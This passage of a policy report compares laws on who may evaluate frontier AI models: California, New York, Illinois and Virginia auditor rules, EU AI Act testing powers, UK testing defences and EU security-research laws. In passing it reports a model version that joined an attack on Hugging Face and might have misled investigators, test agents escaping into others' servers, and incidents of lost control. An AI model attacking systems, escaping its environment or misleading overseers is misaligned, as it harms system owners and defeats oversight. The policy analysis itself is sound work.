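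Registration may also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of administration. If 50 auditors had to cover the estimated cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would exclude many nonprofits. The state could charge less and pay the difference.

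### Which tests count as covered audits

California law requires large developers to comply with their frontier AI frameworks, so an outsider who checks a developer's compliance is probably conducting a covered audit, even though no California law requires the developer to hire the outsider.

The account test probably falls outside AB 1405, because it examines what a model does, not whether a company's controls meet a legal requirement.

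Some research is harder to classify. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the university team posed as a distressed user to check whether the protocol works, it would be testing a process that state law requires, though only from the outside. The word "internal" in the definition suggests an inspection of the company's own systems. The law also defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, whereas the team would be working for itself. However, the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. The agency has the power to remove the doubt with a regulation that excludes research using only public access.

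### New York, Illinois and Virginia

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, would have required outside auditors in its original form, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A bill introduced on 15 May 2026, S10373 (A11636 in the Assembly), would restore the requirement. The bill covers developers of frontier models with revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year, a threshold explained in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

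Under the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), these developers would hire a third-party verifier every year. The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public or the government contradicted the evidence. The verifier would itself publish a summary within 60 days, whereas the federal FRONTIER Act leaves publication to the developer.

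At first, a developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029 it could use only verifiers accredited by the state office that oversees the law. The office would have to check that verifiers had expertise in corporate compliance and frontier model safety, and that they could handle conflicts of interest. It could also bar a verifier's former employees from joining a frontier developer for a period.

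The office's regulations would be due by 1 July 2028, leaving six months to process applications. If the office accredited nobody in time, developers would have no lawful way to get the report and could face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because its duty to hire an IVO starts only after the government has licensed one. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) shows that the New York bill went to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced, with no vote recorded by late July.

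Illinois's SB 315 gives auditors more duties than California does. It requires a yearly compliance audit of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and the developer must provide all reasonably necessary materials. The audit report must describe the methods used, any material deviations from the law and any conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer publishes a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

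An auditor doing the Illinois audits might still need to register in California. Illinois's law largely copies California's requirements for developers, so the auditor may be examining controls that the developer needs to comply with both laws. AB 1405 does not affect audits required by other statutes that become operative before its "effective dates". That clause might exempt the Illinois audits, but it is unclear whether it covers other states' laws or which of AB 1405's dates counts.

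In February 2026, Virginia was considering a full licence. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have required anyone seeking to act as an IVO to get permission from the state's information technology agency. Applicants would name the risks they wanted to verify and propose an acceptable level for each, with measurable targets. A licence could therefore cover biological weapons but not hacking, which is more precise than California's designation. But because applicants would propose their own limits, the state could end up with several definitions of "safe".

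The agency would have had to revoke an IVO's licence if a verified model caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, even if the IVO had done careful work. The agency could have let the IVO fix the problem first if the public interest required it. Developers would not have had to hire an IVO.

A Senate committee proposed turning the bill into a study, and the legislature passed that version by 84 votes to 14 in the House and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to Fathom. The state budgeted $25,000 for the study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gave the commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for IVOs was feasible. If the commission recommended one, it also had to consider whether licensing would work and which agency could run it. Virginia will neither require nor offer licences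 for evaluators until the legislature passes another bill.

### Where the pre-release test stands

| Status | Who grants it | What they check | Is it compulsory? | What the holder may do | How the holder loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California registration, AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency | Required disclosures, with no test of competence | Yes, for covered audits from 2029 | Offer, sell and conduct covered audits | Removal for violations, after notice |
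| California designation, SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, methods, conflicts and independence | No | Present itself as a state-designated IVO | Suspension or termination under rules due by 2028 |
| New York accreditation, S10373 (proposed) | The office that oversees the RAISE Act | Technical and compliance expertise, handling of conflicts | Yes, for the yearly report from 2029 | Produce that report | Revocation under rules due by July 2028 |
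| Illinois, SB 315 | No public body; the developer chooses the auditor | The developer judges the auditor's qualifications | The audit is, but no official status is | Conduct the yearly audit | The developer hires someone else |
| Virginia licence, HB 797 (dropped) | The state's information technology agency | Independence and a plan for each risk | Yes, to act as an IVO | Verify models for the risks named in the licence | Revocation, including for harm from a verified model |

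The nonprofit in the pre-release test probably would not have to register in California, because it would be measuring the model's abilities rather than checking legal compliance. If the developer also asked it to confirm that the company had followed its own framework, the nonprofit would probably need to register from 2029, though registering would not entitle it to access the model.

California's designation could help the nonprofit persuade a developer that it is competent. Under SB 813, an IVO does not have to conduct compliance audits, so a group that only tests models should be able to apply. However, the agency must judge applicants on their ability to assess a model "in operation", and the agency would need to make clear that this includes a model running inside a company before release. Even then, the developer could refuse to provide the version without safeguards.

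In Illinois, or in New York if its bill passed, an auditor would have a legal claim to the materials it reasonably needed. That could include an unreleased model if the developer's framework promised to test such models and the auditor could not otherwise check whether the developer had done so. Only the auditor hired by the developer would have this claim, and only for the compliance report. New York's accreditation would also require expertise in corporate compliance, which a small group of biologists or hackers may not have. Such a group could work for an accredited firm as a specialist, if the firm and the developer agreed.

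Virginia's abandoned licence might have been the best credential for the nonprofit, because it could have covered a single risk such as biological weapons. It would not have given the nonprofit access to the laboratory either, since developers could have ignored every licensed IVO in the state.

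## Evaluation by public authorities and the experts they appoint

A developer that does not want an outside test can usually refuse one, whatever the evaluator's credentials. This changed in the European Union on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to test general-purpose AI models itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission's AI Office runs these evaluations. It can also request technical documents, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

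### When the Commission may test a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two reasons. The office may check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the information it has requested is not enough to tell. It may also investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. In either case, the office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but doesn't need its consent.

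A compliance evaluation therefore starts with written questions, and the AI Office sent its first ones in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the companies that received them. If their answers are inadequate, the office could then test their models.

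Before asking for access, the office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. When the office is investigating a systemic risk, it does not have to send written questions first.

### What access the Commission may demand

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set detailed rules that took effect on 10 August. The Commission may demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. The Commission's testers may inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may receive every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the regulation allows for more. METR negotiated similar access from Anthropic in October, with some exclusions.

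The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission must state its reasons, exactly what it wants and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, which would stop a developer from technically complying by providing a connection too slow to run thousands of tests.

The Commission can order the developer to switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise the developer could learn which questions worried the Commission, or train its next model to do well on them. But developers also use logs to detect misuse and stolen credentials, so with logging off, the Commission and its experts would have to do more of that work themselves.

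A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A very rich developer might prefer paying a fine to giving access, but it could also lose European customers, because the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Refusing access might provide that evidence, but the Commission would still have to show the urgent risk.

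### Whom the Commission may appoint

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It may choose experts through a public call and keep a list of suitable applicants for future appointments. It may also appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's general financial rules.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer, not just the one whose model is under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research would both have recent contracts to declare. The regulation does not automatically bar experts with such contracts, which is sensible, because a strict ban would exclude many of the people who have tested frontier models with deep access.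 The Commission's ability to find experienced evaluators will depend largely on how much weight it gives these contracts.

The developer may object to an expert but has no veto, unlike in a private access programme, where the developer generally decides who gets access. The Commission may dismiss an expert because of an objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information.

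Experts could still depend financially on the company they evaluate. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free. The investigators needed an AI model to read more than 70,000 messages between agents, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, so they could not rule out that it had misled them. An expert working for the Commission might face similar computing costs, and the EU rules don't settle who pays them.

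### The scientific panel

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the AI Office on risks and testing methods and can warn it about particular models. More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), where one of the members works.

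The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the membership rules. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. They may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest, which must also cover close family members' relevant ties.

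These rules are harder to apply to someone who tests models professionally than to a professor. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November to evaluate OpenAI's systems. Because the contract is with Apollo rather than with him personally, the Commission has to judge whether the connection could affect his independence. It would have to review the contract again if it wanted him to carry out an evaluation under Article 92.

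The panel's main power is to issue a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the criteria for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for the alert, which must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the matter. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives.

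An alert lets the panel, a public-interest body outside the Commission's staff, formally warn the AI Office of a danger. It does not compel the office to evaluate the model, and the office can investigate a systemic risk without one. With the support of 20 members, the person leading a panel task can also ask the Commission to request documents from a developer. The office can refuse if it thinks the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the task leader and up to two colleagues may read the documents.

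A university team that finds a serious danger cannot order an evaluation or issue an alert. It could use the AI Office's complaint tool or take its evidence to panel members, who may prepare an alert on their own initiative.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. It also discussed how far people can still monitor models' reasoning and the use of AI to improve AI. Its members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair. The Next Web quotes him as saying that the field is using unproven and flawed tools to make up for far too little human time.

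### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the AI Act doesn't itself require developers to use outside evaluators. That commitment comes from a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies have a good reason to sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will treat following the code as evidence of complying with the Act, while other companies must prove compliance in their own way.

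The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test each model as part of the main risk assessment, in addition to their own tests. A qualified evaluator must:

- have significant expertise in the risk, and the skill and experience to evaluate models;
- have suitable information security;
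- agree to protect commercial secrets, if it needs to see them.

Under the code, an evaluator is independent only if it does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. Signatories must also provide evaluators with adequate computing budgets, so accepting free computing can't automatically end an evaluator's independence. The code does not specify how much free computing would.

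The developer can skip outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. The new model must score at most slightly higher than the older one on relevant tests and raise no materially different danger. A company's most capable new model would rarely qualify.

The other is when the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer may then go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This avoids a problem in New York's bill, where a shortage of accredited verifiers could leave developers unable to comply. But a developer could set its requirements so high that nobody meets them.

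The code also has separate terms for evaluators who study a model once it is on the market.

| | During the main risk assessment | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Qualified independent evaluators | An adequate number of independent evaluators, chosen by published criteria |
| Versions of the model | Where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable public version, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
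| Other access | Where appropriate, raw reasoning, internal activity, gradients, relevant training data and past test results | Raw reasoning, if available |
| Use of the evaluator's data | The developer may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without permission | The developer may use results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on the tests without permission |
| Protection for the evaluator | No specific promise against retaliation | No legal or technical retaliation, on five conditions |

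The code gives 20 business days as an example of a long enough period for most evaluations, which is five times as long as SecureBio had with Astra. An evaluator who might gain access to an unreleased model's weights may have to pass a background check.

After release, evaluators receive much of what Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. The company promises not to sue them or close their accounts over their tests or publications. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication beyond 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy has no such limit.

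The university team in the account test could apply, but it might not qualify. The code concerns systemic risks, and fraud is not one of its main named categories. The team could argue that a model producing persuasive scams at scale counts as harmful manipulation. Even if the developer agreed, it would still have to select the team, and anyone who simply opened an account and started testing would have no clear claim to the promise. The code's commitments are made to the AI Office and are not a contract with the evaluator, so a team that lost its account might have to complain to that office rather than sue.

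The AI Office now wants to define more precisely who is qualified. In July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's report on the meeting, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, describes plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. These requirements are separate from those for the scientific panel and for experts the Commission appoints, according to its *Call for participants* (2026). An evaluator could therefore score well enough for a developer to hire it but not meet the requirements for an official evaluation of the same model.

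If the office used the scores to judge developers' compliance, developers would have a strong reason not to hire evaluators with low scores, even though a high score would not be a licence. This could stop developers from choosing weak or friendly evaluators, but it could also shut out new groups without a published record. The office plans a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for the workshop asks how to account for confidential work when judging an evaluator's record, and whether a regulator should grade evaluators at all.

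### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU already has a system in which a regulator approves a researcher and a company must then cooperate. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, gives approved researchers access to non-public data from very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates which services count as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed procedure for access took effect in October 2025.

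The researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. An application can go to the coordinator in the researcher's own country, but the coordinator where the platform is established makes the decision. For many large American companies that country is Ireland. Applicants must show that they:

- belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests;
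- disclose who funds the work;
- can keep the data secure;
- need the requested data, and no more, to study systemic risks in the EU or the platform's response to them;
- will publish their results free of charge.

The coordinator refuses applicants who do not meet these conditions. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The platform must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides whether to change the request.

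Researchers may also collect data that is already public, under a separate rule in the same article that does not require a coordinator's approval. The Commission enforced this rule in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine shows that the Commission will act when a platform resists research, but it is little evidence of how well the newer approval system works.

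Article 40 is of limited use for testing AI models, because it lets researchers obtain data a platform holds but doesn't give them a right to run experiments. It could still help with a chatbot built into a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images and possible child sexual abuse material linked to Grok, its AI tool. A researcher could ask X for data on how many such images spread and how quickly X removed them. The researcher would need access to the model to find out what Grok would generate without its safeguards.

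Article 40 covers a chatbot with its own website or app only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. The university team could then request records of how people used the service for fraud, but approval of that request would not entitle the team to break the usage policy in its own tests.

### Testing by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

The US government came close to making evaluation compulsory in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. The White House then considered an official review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe".

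The executive order that followed in June was much weaker. According to CSIS, it created a voluntary framework for companies to give the federal government access to models before release. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release. Its tests cover the models' capabilities and their implications for national security.

The US government can also restrict who has access to a model, but this does not give it the power to inspect the model. On 12 June it used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. While such an order applies, a foreign evaluator can't test the model even if the developer wants it to. The order could also have excluded some members of an evaluation team because of their nationality.

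The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent, so Anthropic could leave it out of the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. Both institutes can still offer developers what private evaluators usually cannot, such as classified knowledge about weapons. Developers might also share more with an institute that has no power to punish them. But the institute has to preserve the relationship, much as METR does, and a company can end the arrangement just when a model is most worrying.

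A developer's agreement with a government institute does not give other evaluators access. The nonprofit in the pre-release test would get access through CAISI or the UK institute only if the institute brought it in and the developer's terms allowed this.

### Which route admits the pre-release test

For the nonprofit, which needs an unreleased model without safeguards, the four public routes compare as follows:

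| Route | Who decides that the test happens | Could the nonprofit carry it out? | Does it cover an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 92 of the AI Act | The Commission | Yes, as an appointed expert | Disputed |
| The EU code | The developer, under its commitments as a signatory | Yes, if the developer selects it | Yes |
| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | A national regulator approves access to data | No, because the rule covers platform data | No |
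| US and UK institutes | The institute and the developer together | Only if both agree | Yes |

Article 92 would be the strongest route if it clearly applied before release. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that a model still in its laboratory doesn't yet meet this definition, and so the Commission has no right to test it.

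The Commission can reasonably argue that a finished model waiting for its launch date is no longer a research project. The July regulation also lets the Commission stop a general-purpose model from reaching the market, and that power would be of little use for new models if the Act did not apply to them until launch. But the regulation only implements the Act and can't widen its definition. The Commission's case is therefore good for a model days from release and much weaker for one halfway through development. It is also uncertain for a model that the company plans to use only internally, which could be its most capable.

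Even if the Commission won that argument, the nonprofit could not start the process. It could apply to join the list of experts, but the Commission would choose the model, the timing and the questions. The report might also remain confidential, since appointed experts must protect what they learn. Article 92 gives the experts no defence under criminal law, so it would not by itself allow a test that creates illegal images.

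The nonprofit's best chance of testing a model before release is with a developer that has signed the EU code. The code expressly covers versions with few safeguards. The developer still chooses the evaluator, but it must explain itself to the AI Office if it rejects every qualified applicant.

Article 92 becomes much more useful after release. The Commission could demand the weights or the version without safeguards from a company that has never invited outside evaluators, and appoint the nonprofit to evaluate the model. By then, however, the public would already be using the model, and if the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies.

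## Laws that protect authorised or good-faith testers

Neither a developer's consent nor an official appointment excuses a test that breaks the criminal law. Legislatures have tried two kinds of defence. The United Kingdom's law on testing for illegal images protects only people whom a minister has authorised in advance. Belgium and Portugal protect any security researcher who follows certain rules, with no need to apply first. Authorised testers have more certainty before they start, because researchers who rely on the rules may find out whether they qualified only when a prosecutor or court examines what they did.

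### The UK's technology-testing defence

Suppose the charity in the illegal-content test asks an image model for a picture of child abuse and the model produces one. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, anyone who makes an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child faces up to ten years in prison. A pseudo-photograph is an image, including a computer-generated one, that appears to be a photograph. English courts require a deliberate act by someone who knows it is likely to produce such an image, as the charity's tester would. Even if the model refused, the request might count as an attempt.

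The 1978 Act excuses people who prove that they had to make the image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The charity could argue that its test prevents crime, but it would have to prove this in court after prosecutors had charged it. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says that companies were either legally blocked from this kind of testing or took a significant legal risk by doing it.

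The problem has already stopped one investigation. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, came across chatbot pages that displayed images of confirmed victims. *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026) says the organisation could not test whether the chatbots themselves generated illegal images, because such testing was beyond its legal remit.

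Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to create a defence for "technology testing activities". These include investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create illegal material, such as a model that offenders have retrained on abuse images, and testing whether a technology, such as an ordinary image model, could be used to create it. The power in the original bill covered only child abuse material. The government widened it in November 2025 to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming, according to a letter from a Home Office minister, *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025).

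The defence will not protect anyone until ministers have made two further decisions. They must first consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within those authorities' powers, then make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. A Secretary of State must then authorise particular testers, which does not require a vote in Parliament. The memorandum justifies the lack of a vote on the grounds that authorisation is "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and that ministers may need to approve new testers quickly. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says that AI developers and charities such as the IWF could be among those authorised. Ministers could also authorise officials in their own departments.

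The Act lists the offences to which the defence can apply, and the list covers most of what the charity would need to do:

| Step in the test | Offence it might commit in England and Wales | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model until it produces an image | Making an indecent image of a child | Yes |
| Keep the image as evidence | Possessing it | Yes |
| Show the image to the developer | Distributing or showing it | Yes |
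| Download a model that offenders have retrained | Possessing a child abuse image generator | Yes, though this offence was not yet in force in August 2026 |
| Write down which prompts worked | Possessing guidance on creating such images, under a change in the law also not yet in force in August | Yes |
| Break into a developer's server to reach an unreleased model | Unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act | No |

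The list also leaves out some offences that the same Act creates, including possession of pornography that shows sex with someone who appears to be under 16. That offence has its own defence for people with a legitimate reason. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation.

Most of the conditions on testers are still undecided. The Act allows ministers to set conditions, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to recover the government's costs. They can also make breaching a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards against leaks and support researchers' wellbeing.

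A charity will want to know whether it would lose the whole defence if it broke a condition. If a tester kept an illegal file a day longer than allowed, a fine might be proportionate, but without the defence the tester could be prosecuted for possessing the file. The memorandum suggests fining authorised testers who substantially fail to comply. The regulations should make clear whether those testers could also be prosecuted for the underlying offence.

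Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence. There is no public sign that they have made the regulations or authorised anyone. Until they do, the charity faces much the same legal risk as before the Act.

Child-protection groups also want testing to be compulsory. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* argues that permitting tests is "not the same as requiring them" and calls for mandatory assessment before a model goes on the market. The NSPCC, a children's charity, made a similar demand when the government announced the defence, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025). When asked in Parliament about a legal requirement to test, the AI minister pointed to the new power for developers to test their models and said that no option had been ruled out (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial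 Intelligence*).

An authorised charity may therefore have trouble getting access to a model. It can download a model whose weights are public. For a model on a company's servers, it needs an account, and it also needs the company's agreement because its prompts would break almost any usage policy. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that authorised testers would be able to assess models before release, but section 111 does not require a developer to hand over a model.

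### The United States has no equivalent

US federal law bans computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child being abused, and images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate statute covers obscene images of children, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. The Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual images in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), so some wholly synthetic images may be lawful. But a tester can't know in advance whether a model will produce one of these images or the likeness of a real child from its training data.

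Federal law contains no general exception for testing AI models. It gives a defence to someone who possessed fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This might protect a person who received an image by accident, but it is little use to a charity that wants to run several hundred prompts to measure how often the safeguards fail.

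Testers can instead check separately whether a model produces pictures of children and whether it produces adult pornography, then infer that it might combine the two. This may identify a dangerous model, but it does not show whether a filter would block the combination.

The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025, would encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse images. The bill would support the charity's alternative of examining the data, but it would not allow anyone to generate an illegal image in a test.

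### Security research in Belgium and Portugal

Belgium has protected good-faith security researchers since February 2023, and the current rules are in its cybersecurity law of 26 April 2024. Researchers may look for flaws in an organisation's systems without first asking the organisation or registering with the government. To keep the protection, they must:

- act without any intent to defraud or cause harm;
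- do no more than is necessary and proportionate to confirm and report the flaw;
- send a short report to the organisation and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of finding a potential flaw, and a full one within 72 hours;
- get the centre's agreement before publishing details of the flaw.

For some sensitive systems, such as those of the intelligence services and the courts, researchers also need a written agreement in advance.

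Portugal added a similar rule to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers must act solely to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them, and may not seek financial gain beyond normal professional pay. The law prohibits several methods, including phishing, stealing passwords, installing malicious software and flooding a system with traffic. Researchers must report a flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, keep any data they obtain confidential, and delete it within ten days of the owner fixing the flaw.

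The Belgian and Portuguese laws go further than a company's safe harbour, because they protect researchers whom the system's owner never invited. They also go further than the US charging policy, because a defendant can rely on them in court. But each law covers only offences under its own country's law. A researcher in Brussels who tests a server in Virginia could comply with every Belgian rule and still face a claim under the CFAA.

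The rules are hard to apply to AI because they were written for researchers looking for security flaws. Suppose the university team in the account test is in Belgium and finds that a chatbot helps with fraud in one attempt out of ten. If this counts as a flaw, the team would have to send its first report within a day of the first worrying answer, perhaps months before it could calculate a reliable rate, and would need a government body's agreement to publish. If it is just undesirable model behaviour, the law gives the team no protection. Either way, the team's most likely problem is a suspended account, which the hacking offences don't cover.

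The agent test fits even less well, because an agent that leaves its test environment and enters someone else's server is not looking for a flaw to report to the owner. A safe harbour that allowed only the minimum intrusion would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and rightly so, because Hugging Face was entitled to decide who could use its servers for an experiment.

### The campaign to change the Computer Misuse Act

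Britain's main anti-hacking law has no defence for research. Since 2020 the CyberUp Campaign, a coalition backed by security companies, has lobbied for one. Under its proposal, a court would consider whether the work's benefits outweighed the harm, whether the researcher's actions were proportionate, and the researcher's intent and competence.

During debates on what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, members of the House of Lords proposed a defence for acts that were necessary to detect or prevent crime or were justified in the public interest. Ministers objected that criminals could use it to escape prosecution, and the Act passed without it. By December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who keep to certain safeguards when they find and report flaws. The government had not published a proposal by 9 February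 2026, when Jarvis said only, in the parliamentary answer *Cybersecurity* (Jarvis, 2026), that a review was continuing and that the Home Office would give an update "in due course".

Supporters of reform disagree about how a researcher should prove competence. One option is to restrict the defence to people with a recognised accreditation. The police could then check a list before seizing someone's computers, and an intruder could not simply claim afterwards to have been doing research. The requirement would also exclude people who do not know how to test a hospital's system safely.

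But accreditation shows only what someone knows, so a defence that depended on it would protect people for being approved rather than for how they acted. An accredited tester can steal data, and a self-taught student can find a dangerous flaw and report it carefully. Foreign researchers, hobbyists and people between jobs would also be less likely to pay for a British qualification.

It is better to treat accreditation as evidence of competence than to make it compulsory. A court could weigh it alongside the researcher's experience and precautions. This matters even more in AI, where there is no settled professional qualification and useful testers include biologists, child-protection workers and artists. Strict rules on reporting and on causing no more intrusion than necessary address the government's reasonable concern about false claims of research more directly than a certificate does.

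### What an evaluator's licence would change

An evaluator's licence, such as the one proposed in the FRONTIER Act, would allow its holder to produce assessments that the law requires. It would not by itself make any particular test lawful. Other provisions might do so, but each solves a different problem:

| Provision | Does it supply the system owner's consent? | Does it override the terms of service? | Does it excuse a crime? |
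|---|---|---|---|
| A licence with no other rights | No | No | No |
| A developer's duty to give a licensed evaluator access | In effect, for the developer's own systems | Yes, where the terms would block that access | No, though entering with consent is not hacking |
| Immunity for losses that an approved model causes | No | No | No |
| The UK testing defence, once regulations are in place | No | No | Yes, for the listed offences |

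Under anti-hacking laws, the test is whether someone entitled to control the computer has allowed the access. A government that licenses an evaluator certifies that the evaluator is fit for a job, but it doesn't control the developer's servers, so the licence alone can't give consent on the developer's behalf. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but a licensed private evaluator is not one of those agencies.

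Parliament or Congress could provide the missing permission in legislation. Other statutes can already authorise conduct that the Computer Misuse Act would otherwise prohibit. A British licensing law could therefore allow an evaluator to enter a developer's system without the developer's agreement. It would have to grant that power expressly, since a general power to "evaluate frontier models" might not cover bypassing a password, and it would probably have to set strict limits.

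**A duty to give access**, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, is safer. The developer would create the accounts, so the evaluator would enter with consent, even if the developer gave it reluctantly. A developer that refused could face penalties, but the evaluator still could not enter without permission. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator with the power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

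The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers' consent, and its recent experience illustrates why such a duty would help. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The UK's AI minister later confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Developers could still refuse a private British evaluator in the same way, even if it had a licence.

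Even a compulsory right of access covers only the developer's own systems, so testing an agent would still require consent from the owners of any other systems involved.

The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed evaluators does not fill this gap. It covers losses caused by a model the evaluator assessed, not an intrusion by the evaluator's own agent during a test, and it is not a defence to a criminal charge.

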